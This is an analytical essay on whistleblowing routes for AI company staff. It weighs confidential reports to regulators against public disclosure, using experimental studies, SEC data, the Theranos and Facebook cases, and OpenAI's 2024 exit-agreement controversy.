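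Suppose 100 companies each have one employee who could report a hidden danger, and 20 of these employees do. An authority that inspects only after a report visits 20 companies, and each immediately knows that its employee reported it. If the companies had threatened to ruin the employee whenever an inspector arrived, employees could stay safe by saying nothing, and the reports would soon stop.

Now suppose the authority also picks 30 of the other 80 companies at random and inspects those. Only 20 of its 50 inspections then follow a report, so a company that blames its employee after an inspection will be wrong 60% of the time. If companies carry out the threat anyway, they will punish 30 people who kept quiet along with the 20 informants, which is expensive and bad for morale. The threat also deters employees much less, because keeping quiet no longer guarantees that they will escape punishment.

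Random inspections hide reporters less well if they succeed in encouraging more employees to report. If 40 employees come to trust the authority and report, and it still makes 30 random inspections, inspected companies that blame the employee will be right 57% of the time. So the authority needs more random inspections as reports become more common. It could also leave some reports unanswered to make it harder for companies to infer who reported, but few officials would want to defend that policy after a catastrophe.

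In this model, routine inspections ("police patrols") make it safer for staff to report problems ("fire alarms"), which is a reason to have both. An AI safety institute that tests every new model can follow up a tip during a test it would have run anyway, so the company can't infer from the test that someone reported it. An office that investigates only after complaints can't protect its informants this way, because each investigation shows that someone complained, at companies where perhaps a dozen people know about a given problem. Newspapers can't do it either, since they would have to print false stories at random.

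In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about harassment by their supervisors. For some workers, chosen at random, the survey tool recorded about 2 in every 10 answers as complaints whatever the worker said. A worker who had complained could then plausibly deny it if the answers leaked.

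Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from 1.5%, and reports of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%. Reports of threatening behaviour, which workers had been more willing to mention in the ordinary survey, rose by 45% from 9.9%. Having the interviewer build rapport by chatting about family and hobbies had no significant effect, and neither did leaving out the question about which team the worker belonged to. Workers seem to have cared more about being protected even if their answers leaked than about rapport with the interviewer.

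The researchers can correct the totals for false complaints because they know how many to expect. If 26% of the recorded answers are complaints, they subtract the automatic 20% and divide by the remaining 80%, which gives a true rate of 7.5%. But at the 7.7% rate of sexual harassment that Boudreau and colleagues estimated, only about 29% of recorded complaints would come from workers who meant to complain. An AI regulator could therefore use such a survey of safety staff to decide which company to question first, but could not rely on a single recorded answer in court.

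The factory data are also evidence against waiting for a second witness. In teams where at least one worker had suffered physical harassment, the chance that a second had too was only 14%, and for sexual harassment it was 8%. A rule that required two complaints would have missed most cases. AI staff who work on the same model are more likely to see the same problem, so corroboration may be easier for them, but such a rule would still miss a danger that only one evaluator had noticed.

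### Whether officials believe protected informants

Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal can make reports both more common and less convincing. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran a laboratory experiment with 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, they put the players in groups of four. An employer chose whether to break a rule at the expense of a passive third party. An employee then chose whether to report the employer, truthfully or not, and a prosecutor who saw only the report decided whether to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee, unless the employee was protected.

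When every report brought protection, the share of real misbehaviour that employees reported rose from 76 to 97% among less productive employees, whom employers usually wanted to replace, and from 64 to 89% among productive ones. False reports rose too, from 23 to 81% among the less productive, who could save their jobs by sending one. Prosecutors became warier and investigated 65% of reports, compared with 93% when employees had no protection. As a result, the share of misbehaviour that went undetected rose from 29 to 38%, even though employees reported more of it.

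Mechtenberg and colleagues then tested stricter rules that protected the person reporting only if the prosecutor investigated the report, or only if the investigation confirmed it.

| When employees had protection | Reports that were true | Reports that prosecutors investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 93% |
| After any report | 58% | 65% |
| Only if the prosecutor investigated | 54% | 79% |
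| Only if the investigation confirmed the report | 76% | 79% |

A prosecutor lost 10 points for investigating real misbehaviour and 20 for ignoring it. If there was no misbehaviour, the prosecutor lost 20 points for investigating and none for doing nothing. Investigating therefore lost fewer points on average only when the report had more than a two-thirds chance of being true. Prosecutors who knew that 58% of protected reports were true, and cared only about points, should have ignored all of them, but prosecutors investigated 65%.

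The strictest rule made reports more reliable than no protection did, yet prosecutors investigated fewer of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underrate any report from someone who has protection. If real officials do the same, narrowing SB 53 to safety staff might reduce frivolous reports without making the Attorney General more willing to act on the rest. By the same reasoning, officials may take a public warning more seriously, because a person who goes to the press in California usually has no statutory protection.

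Severe penalties can make accusations less credible in another way. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a boss who might abuse several subordinates. If the penalty is very large, a boss who has abused one subordinate has strong reasons not to abuse another. Each victim therefore expects to be the only one with a true accusation, but wants to speak only if others will. Accusations then depend on guesses about what others will do, so an outsider can learn very little from them. Reducing the penalty is one way to make accusations more informative.

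For AI, the model suggests that an authority able to start with an inquiry might receive better information than one that can only halt a release. But the model fits AI only loosely. The problem it describes arises because one victim's experience makes another's less likely, whereas the danger of an AI system usually doesn't depend on which employee observes it.

### Whether publicity encourages people to speak

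Publicity affects whether people decide to report wrongdoing. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes an experiment on this decision with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Managers in small invented firms could break the law, which earned money for the firm and took money from six "members of the public". Employees said in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost them the equivalent of $2.50 and led automatically to a fine for the manager.

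The researchers varied whether employees could earn a $5 reward for reporting, and whether employees knew that members of the public could send them a smiling or frowning face afterwards. Between sessions, they also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's offence cost them money. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

| | No reward, no public judgment | Reward only | Public judgment only | Both |
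|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

Overall, public judgment lowered willingness to report by about 16 percentage points when the public didn't know it had lost money, and raised it by about the same amount when the public knew. The increase came only from employees who could also earn a reward. The individual percentages are rough because the experiment spread just 206 employees over eight versions of the game. The game also represented public disapproval with a frowning face, which is milder than hostile press coverage.

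The dependence on visible harm may still apply to AI. Before an accident, the danger from a model is a forecast that most people haven't heard of, and staff who expect the public to see them as cranks or traitors may prefer to report confidentially. After an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, they can expect more sympathy. Public disclosures might therefore cluster after visible accidents, when officials also have other reasons to act, which would make publicity look more effective than it is.

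### Four conditions for state action

The experiments leave out much of what makes an AI regulator's job difficult. Investigators in the Hamburg experiment always learned the truth, whereas a regulator could spend months on a claim that a model might escape control and still not know whether it was true. The fine in the Santa Barbara experiment was automatic, so no official had to decide anything. None of the three experiments let informants choose between reporting to an authority and going to a newspaper, and none included an official who believed a report but had no legal power to act on it.

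Putting the models together with the law gives four conditions that a warning must meet before the state acts:

1. It reaches someone with power over the company.
2. That person believes it.
3. The problem falls within that person's power.
4. That person wants to act.

A warning leads to action only if all four conditions hold, so the chance of action is the product of their four probabilities, each calculated assuming the earlier conditions hold. The figures below are illustrative guesses, not estimates from data. They compare a confidential report to California's Attorney General with a public resignation, for the two versions of the San Francisco memo: danger only, and danger with a false statement.

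| Condition | False statement, confidential | False statement, public | Danger only, confidential | Danger only, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches someone with power | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Official believes it | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Problem falls within official's power | 80% | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| Official wants to act | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| **All four** | **22%** | **16%** | **3%** | **10%** |

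The confidential report is easier to believe because the Attorney General can see the memo, while the public resignation gives officials more motivation to act because voters are watching. These two advantages are roughly equal, so the main difference between the routes is legal power. A public warning about a lawful danger also reaches legislators, who aren't limited to enforcing existing law.

The confidential route's lead in the false-statement case is fragile. The two routes would be equally likely to lead to action if the chance that the Attorney General wants to act on a private report fell from 50 to 36%. The public route's lead in the danger-only case is harder to close. The chance that the problem falls within the Attorney General's power would have to rise from 10 to 36%, which would probably take new legislation. Better evidence could not close the gap, because even if the Attorney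 General believed every confidential report, the chance of action would rise only from about 3 to 5%.

The percentages also give all state action equal weight. A confidential report about a false statement would most likely lead to an investigation or a lawsuit against one company (grade 2 or 3). A public warning about a lawful danger might lead to a hearing within weeks, but a binding rule could take years, and the company might release the model in the meantime.

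A researcher with evidence of the false statement could use both routes, going to the Attorney General first and resigning publicly if nothing happened. If the two attempts were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 34%. The real figure would be lower, because a warning that failed in private for lack of evidence would probably fail in public for the same reason. The second attempt helps most when the Attorney General believed the report but saw no advantage in acting on it.

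## Whistleblowing records from other industries and surveys of AI staff

The percentages in that comparison were guesses. Industries with a longer history of whistleblowing are the obvious place to look for better ones. Nobody seems to have done the ideal study, which would follow a few hundred similar warnings, some sent to regulators and some to newspapers, and count how many led to action. The existing studies are narrower and mostly cover finance, where the SEC counts its tips and lawsuits leave records of how frauds came to light.

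### Thirty famous cases

The shift towards outside recipients in Beri and Baker's sample does not show that outside reports work better. People usually stop reporting once a report works, so the last report gets the credit whoever received it. The sample also has no failures for comparison. If failed whistleblowers had ended up reporting outside just as often, going outside would have made no difference to the chance of success, but the figures for the successes would be the same. Beri and Baker also count regulators and newspapers together as outside recipients.

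The four whistleblowers in the sample who sought anonymity all gave their material to journalists or to WikiLeaks. Investigators still identified two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, and both went to prison. Nobody in the sample reported anonymously to a regulator, so these cases can't show how safe that is.

Doubt that anyone would act on a report discouraged 12 of the 17 whistleblowers for whom Beri and Baker found evidence on the question, though all 17 still reported. This doubt is probably at least as common among people who kept quiet, so an authority that rarely shows results may miss reports it would have acted on.

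### What the SEC's tip counts show

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The previous year's figures were similar, with 24,980 tips and 47 people receiving awards. Dividing 48 by 27,000 gives 0.18%, or about one tip in 560, but this is not the programme's success rate:

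- Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips. Leaving those out raises the figure to 0.32%.
- Awards usually come years after the tips that earned them. If 1% of tips earned an award five years later, and the number of tips doubled in the meantime, dividing this year's awards by this year's tips would give 0.5%.
- A tip can earn an award only if it leads to penalties above $1 million. One that leads to an inquiry or a smaller fine counts as a failure.
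- The SEC pays a share of the money it collects. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower's information substantially advanced an investigation, but the SEC had collected nothing, so it paid nothing.
- Several people can share an award. The awards in fiscal 2025 concerned only 31 enforcement actions.

The total paid is no better a measure, because a few large cases dominate it. The SEC awarded $255 million in fiscal 2024, about four times as much as in 2025, to almost the same number of people.

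The SEC (2026) filed 235 standalone enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, on all subjects and from all kinds of leads. Even if each had started with a different tip, fewer than 2% of the roughly 15,000 tips a year from everyone except the two prolific senders would have led to an action. So the average tip very rarely leads to enforcement (grade 3). But the average tip may be poor, and a researcher with internal test results and a clear breach of law to report should do much better.

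But regulators can fail to act even on good evidence. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Beri and Baker's sample, first gave the SEC evidence of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud in May 2000, and by his own account reported it five times. The SEC looked into Madoff more than once but missed the fraud, which collapsed only in December 2008. Two financial publications questioned Madoff's returns in 2001, but that didn't lead the SEC to uncover the fraud either. The SEC had the power to act and received the warnings, but its staff did not understand or believe them. Regulators could easily respond the same way to a technical warning about an AI model.

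### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known study of how frauds come to light is Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They began with shareholder lawsuits against large US companies between 1996 and 2004, discarded the weak ones and kept 216 alleged frauds. For each, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had first exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

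Employees exposed 17% of those cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%.

These shares don't show which route works better for staff. The employee group includes people who told an authority and people who told a reporter, because Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when a story cited no source, named or unnamed. They also warn that an employee may have secretly tipped off whoever got the credit. If a confidential tip led the SEC to open a case, the case could count as the SEC's own discovery.

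The study also shows that the best-known whistleblower in a scandal may not be the one who brought it to light. Sherron Watkins became known as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with starting the scandal.

When the study gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose from 13 to 24%, and no other group gained nearly as much. The study attributes this to journalists' incentives, since exposing a famous company does more for a reporter's career. Publicity itself may also have led to larger fines and settlements, which would be direct evidence that public disclosure leads to stronger action. The data fit both explanations.

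Of the journalists who exposed a fraud, 18% had won a promotion within a year, compared with 10% of similar colleagues. Of the employees who exposed one and whose names were known, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The paper gives the share of these whistleblowing employees who hid their identity as 37% in its detailed analysis and 45% in its introduction.

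Money seems to have encouraged employees to expose fraud more than legal protection did. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Weak lawsuits were no more common in health care, which is some evidence against the fear that rewards attract false claims. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the job protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect, but their data end only two years after the act passed, so they are weak evidence that protection never helps. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 53 offers protection without a reward.

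### What an informant adds to an open case

Informants can also help officials who are already investigating. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) examined cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice had brought over false financial reporting since 2002, and compared those that involved an employee whistleblower with those that did not. Its main source was 934 complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles claims of retaliation against financial whistleblowers and must pass the allegations to the SEC.

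ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), from the university of one of the researchers, gives the estimated differences:

| Outcome | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentences | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

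The dollar figures are uncertain because a few enormous penalties distort them. An earlier version of the research, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), used cases going back to 1978 and estimated that a whistleblower added an average of $77 million to a company's penalties. Employees may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have led to heavy penalties anyway. The earlier version tried to correct for this by controlling for signs of severity, such as the fall in share price and the number of senior executives involved, and still found a large difference in penalties.

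Of the 148 whistleblowers in the later study, 135 are recorded as coming forward after the first known official inquiry. If those dates are right, confidential informants mostly strengthen cases and seldom start them. But most of the dates are when the whistleblower complained to OSHA of retaliation, which an employee can do only after reporting something to someone. Some of the 135 may therefore have tipped off officials earlier.

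Every case in the data ended in enforcement, so the research can't show how often a tip leads to a case. It suggests, though, that a confidential report is especially useful once an investigation is open. An OpenAI employee with relevant documents would probably have achieved more by giving them to California's Attorney General during the 2026 investigation than a year earlier, when no one at the office was working on such a case.

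### What happens when a newspaper closes

*When the local newspaper leaves town*, by Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, uses newspaper closures to test whether the press restrains companies. The data cover 26,450 violations of federal rules, from pollution to workplace safety, at 10,647 sites owned by listed companies between 2000 and 2017. The study compares the change in violations at sites near a closed newspaper with the change elsewhere over the same period.

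In the three years after a local newspaper closed, recorded violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The effect was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, and among large companies or those that the local press had covered heavily. A declining local economy could have harmed both newspapers and corporate behaviour, so Heese and colleagues also looked at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising income from newspapers. Violations rose after those closures too.

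The study shows that publicity deters misconduct, but not that it makes officials act. If regulators had relied on local reporters to find violations, closures should have reduced recorded violations, because more would have gone unnoticed. Recorded violations rose instead, so regulators must have had other ways of finding many of them. Misconduct probably rose by more than 1.1%, since some of it would have gone undetected.

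Public disclosure by an AI employee can therefore work without any state action, if the company changes its behaviour to avoid another story. Counting only official responses would miss this benefit. But a single leak may not deter an AI company for long, because it doesn't bring the years of scrutiny that a local newspaper gives a factory.

### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed it could run many different blood tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, who both worked there until 2014, came to believe its machines gave patients unreliable results. In March 2014 Shultz wrote under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulator about how the company handled its accuracy checks. An official replied that what he described would break the rules, but no public action followed that year.

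In 2015 both became confidential sources for John Carreyrou, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Lawyers for Theranos threatened to sue Cheung. In September she wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies laboratories, and its inspectors arrived later that month. The *Journal* published its first story on 15 October.

The story can't have started the inspection, because the inspectors arrived before it was published. Cheung's letter wasn't the only reason for the inspection either, since CMS combined the investigation of her complaint with a routine check to renew the laboratory's certificate. But the inspectors did know from her letter what to look for. A routine visit also gives an informant some cover, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend based on their model.

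In January 2016 CMS declared that failings at Theranos's laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. In July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, from owning or running a laboratory for two years. By then Theranos had faced nine months of hostile coverage, which would have made a lenient decision hard to defend. The *Journal*'s reporting probably mattered more for the fraud cases that the SEC and federal prosecutors brought against Holmes in 2018, because CMS had no authority over what the company told investors.

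### Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in May 2021. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them on 13 September. That month, her lawyers filed at least eight SEC complaints arguing that Facebook had misled its investors. She identified herself on television on 3 October and testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later.

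On 14 September, the day the *Journal* reported on Facebook's research into Instagram's effects on teenagers, two senators announced an investigation. They questioned a Facebook executive at a hearing on 30 September, before the public knew who Haugen was. The senators had said in their announcement that they were in touch with a whistleblower, so they may have heard part of the story privately.

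In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people, and in October 2023 dozens of states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. Haugen's lawyers had contacted several attorneys general privately, so these actions can't be attributed to publicity alone either. The SEC is not known to have brought any case over her complaints.

The table shows a grade for the state action that followed each step in the two cases. Either her testimony or the earlier leak could have contributed to the state action in the last two Facebook entries.

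| Step | State action that followed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shultz's confidential report to New York, March 2014 | None known that year | None |
| Cheung's confidential letter to CMS, September 2015 | Inspection the same month | 2 |
| | Certificate revoked, July 2016 | 5, as the nearest equivalent of a halt |
| *Journal* story on Theranos, October 2015 | Federal fraud cases, 2018 | 3 |
| Haugen's confidential complaints to the SEC, September 2021 | None known | None |
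| Haugen's leak to the *Journal*, September 2021 | Senate investigation and hearing within weeks | 1 |
| Haugen's testimony, October 2021 | State investigation, November 2021 | 2 |
| | State lawsuits, October 2023 | 3 |

No federal rule followed. The two senators introduced a bill on children's online safety in February 2022. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

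The highest grade in the table followed a confidential report, and the quickest response from legislators followed a leak. How well the recipient's powers fit the problem explains both results better than whether the disclosure was confidential. Cheung described a badly run laboratory to the agency that certifies laboratories. Haugen's main concern was harm to users, which the SEC could address only as a question of what Facebook had told investors. AI staff are usually closer to Haugen's position, because no agency certifies frontier models as CMS certifies laboratories.

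### What AI staff know and trust

There is little public data on which routes AI staff would use. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI staff who want to raise concerns, runs the most relevant survey. It asks employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to say anonymously what would stop them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they could use. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it. AIWI promises a report, but its description of the survey gives no results or sample size.

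AIWI can't verify respondents directly without destroying their anonymity, so it recruits through routes that give some indication of where people work, asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer and removes inconsistent responses. These checks should keep out most impostors, but the respondents will still be volunteers. People with a grievance may be keener to answer a whistleblowing group's survey, while the most frightened may not risk it, so it's hard to guess which way the results will be biased. The automatic false complaints that Boudreau and colleagues used in Bangladesh might make frightened staff more willing to respond.

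AIWI is also not neutral. Its founder, Koch (2026), argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI exposed the risks of self-policing. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. AIWI would have difficulty surveying a representative sample of staff there.

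A broader study suggests that many concerns never reach a regulator or a reporter. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82% of AI workers stayed quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked for a frontier developer, and some who stayed quiet in meetings may have talked to a manager privately. Still, people afraid to disagree in front of colleagues are unlikely to resign with a public statement, so a confidential channel may be the only one they would consider.

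AIWI has also reviewed the cases of six publicly named AI whistleblowers. It found that all six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that the company changed something as a result in each case. People in Beri and Baker's sample also generally moved outwards. The selection problem is the same too, because a complaint that the company resolved quietly would not have made anyone's name public. Changes inside a company are also not state action. For example, one case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit, which put no legal obligation on Google.

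### What company policies promise

An employee deciding whether to try an internal channel first would want to know what the company's policy protects. *Call on AI companies*, which launched AIWI's campaign for more openness, reported that in July 2025 only one of the six companies it examined, OpenAI, published its whistleblowing policy. SB 53 has since given covered employees an anonymous channel, but staff in other jobs still depend on what their company chooses to offer.

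In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, four companies said that their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring them to be certain. That matches the standard of belief in SB 53, and it would cover a researcher who misread a test result. But these are the companies' own accounts, and managers may not follow the policies. The institute asked companies about whistleblowing again for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with 16 questions, more than on any other subject in its company survey.

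Safety frameworks, the documents describing how companies will manage catastrophic risks, also affect what staff can report, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might give a worried employee someone independent to approach.

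The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down. The frameworks' vague wording is a more direct problem for staff. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a company promised only to consider pausing, an engineer who sees managers ignore alarming test results can't easily show that they broke that promise. Vaguer frameworks make it more likely that staff will have a danger to report but no breach of law.

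## OpenAI's exit agreements before the press and the SEC

People leaving OpenAI before May 2024 probably had a breach of law to report, because the company asked them to sign contracts that seem to have broken a federal rule. Those contracts also discouraged them from telling anyone. Their grievance reached a news site in May 2024 and the SEC in June, making it the closest case in AI to a matched comparison of public disclosure and confidential reporting. The match is imperfect because the press got the story first and the SEC complaint covered some terms that the first stories hadn't mentioned.

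### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement clause, which barred former employees from criticising the company. Piper (2024) reported in the Vox story *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the ban lasted for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Former employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which were likely worth millions of dollars.

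Former employees then gave Vox more documents for a second story. People had 60 days to sign a release or lose their shares, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one person took legal advice and declined to sign, the company changed its threat and told him he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would have kept his shares but might never have been able to sell them.

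Two other alleged terms bear more directly on reports to government. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the people who complained to the SEC, wrote that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award. The SEC has the contracts, but the complaint is confidential, so outsiders can't check the wording. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, which may be true, but a departing employee would have been looking at the contract rather than the policy.

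### Six days from the first story to the release

The threat to equity had been in the exit papers since 2019. It stayed secret partly because anyone who signed also promised not to mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign, so he could confirm publicly that he had given up his shares to remain free to speak. He had posted that he quit after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). In terms of the signalling model, he accepted a financial loss that few insincere critics would have accepted. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

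Piper's story appeared on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the equity provision and wrote that the company had never used it and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Vox reported that Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that handled staff equity, which gave it similar powers. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about the apparent contradiction.

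On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to CNBC, the company promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clause, except in agreements where the company had likewise promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of former staff.

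OpenAI might have made some changes anyway. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had noticed the provision about a month earlier and had been working on a fix. But that same spring, the company was still pressing people to sign within a week. Altman's first apology dealt only with equity, and OpenAI released people from the ban on criticism after Vox had obtained the second set of documents. So the reporting very probably determined when OpenAI acted, and may well have made it concede more.

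No official is known to have pressured OpenAI during those six days. The release was a change by the company, not state action, but it may have made later warnings possible. In April 2025, 12 former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Under the old terms, a former employee might have lost all their vested shares for making that statement.

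### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and four other former OpenAI employees signed by name. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, less than two weeks after the company had promised not to enforce its ban on criticism. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a frontier developer who signed by name.

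The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
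4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the letter's first demand by releasing former staff. The fourth demand asked for more protection than American whistleblower law gives anyone at a private company, but the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public. The EU's Whistleblower Directive uses a similar order. The letter can be read as an argument for confidential reporting, made by people who thought no adequate channel existed.

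They argued against relying on existing law because it focused on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 later addressed this for covered employees in California, but it did not protect them for taking concerns to an independent organisation, which the second and third demands would have allowed.

That omission became important in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, amid reports that they had shared information with an outside AI safety group. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but they deny sharing anything confidential outside the company. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who knew of no law protecting disclosures to such groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Twenty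 House Democrats sent OpenAI questions about the firings on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Their letter was an inquiry (grade 1) that followed press coverage.

### From the SEC to a senator to a newspaper

In June 2024, one or more people anonymously filed the formal complaint with the SEC through Kohn's law firm. Kohn (2024) explained in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that the complaint asked the SEC to investigate the agreements and any misconduct they might have scared employees out of reporting. On 1 July he sent a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, urging him to start the investigation immediately.

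Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause and to fine the company for each improper contract. He also wanted OpenAI to tell all past and current employees that they could report violations to the SEC in confidence. He acknowledged that the company might already be reforming because of the publicity, but argued that other AI companies would take notice only if the SEC enforced its rule.

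The complainants also gave a copy of the letter to the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who had campaigned against restrictive nondisclosure agreements for more than a decade. Grassley's office passed it to The Washington Post, which published *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) on 13 July. It is unclear whether the complainants wanted the letter in the press. Kohn's firm called it leaked, but also put out a press release within a day and offered the full text to anyone who wanted it.

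The publicity did not expose the complainants. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto said in its press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), that their identities and the details of the complaint had to remain confidential. A whistleblower can therefore get much of the benefit of publicity without being named if the allegation rests on documents that hundreds of people have seen. A report about one test result known to a dozen colleagues would be harder to publish safely.

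### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* quotes the rule's opening: "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to impede such communication breaks the rule.

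The rule applies to private companies such as OpenAI. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company in Nebraska, for making departing employees give up whistleblower awards. CFO Dive quotes an SEC regional director who said the rule applies to both public and private companies. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that the SEC had found no evidence that Monolith's terms discouraged anyone from reporting, but the SEC still treated the wording as an obstacle. OpenAI therefore could not have avoided liability simply by showing that it had never carried out its threats.

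Kohn could cite an earlier case for each kind of term he alleged. The table also includes Monolith and a later case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker.

| Term alleged at OpenAI | Companies that paid penalties over similar terms |
|---|---|
| Company consent before telling federal authorities | KBR, 2015: $130,000 |
| Giving up whistleblower awards | BlueLinx, 2016: $265,000; Monolith, 2023: $225,000; Foot Locker, 2026: $148,000 |
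| No exception for reports to the SEC | Brink's, 2022: $400,000 |
| Secrecy about the agreement itself | J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024: $18 million |

The J.P. Morgan case concerned agreements with clients, so the smaller penalties are better guides to what OpenAI might have paid. According to *SEC Enforcement* (2026), a note on TheCorporateCounsel.net, Foot Locker's agreements covered about 148 departing employees, so its penalty was roughly $1,000 per employee. If OpenAI had used 500 improper agreements, its fine at that rate would have been $500,000. A single departing OpenAI employee could have had shares worth more than that at stake.

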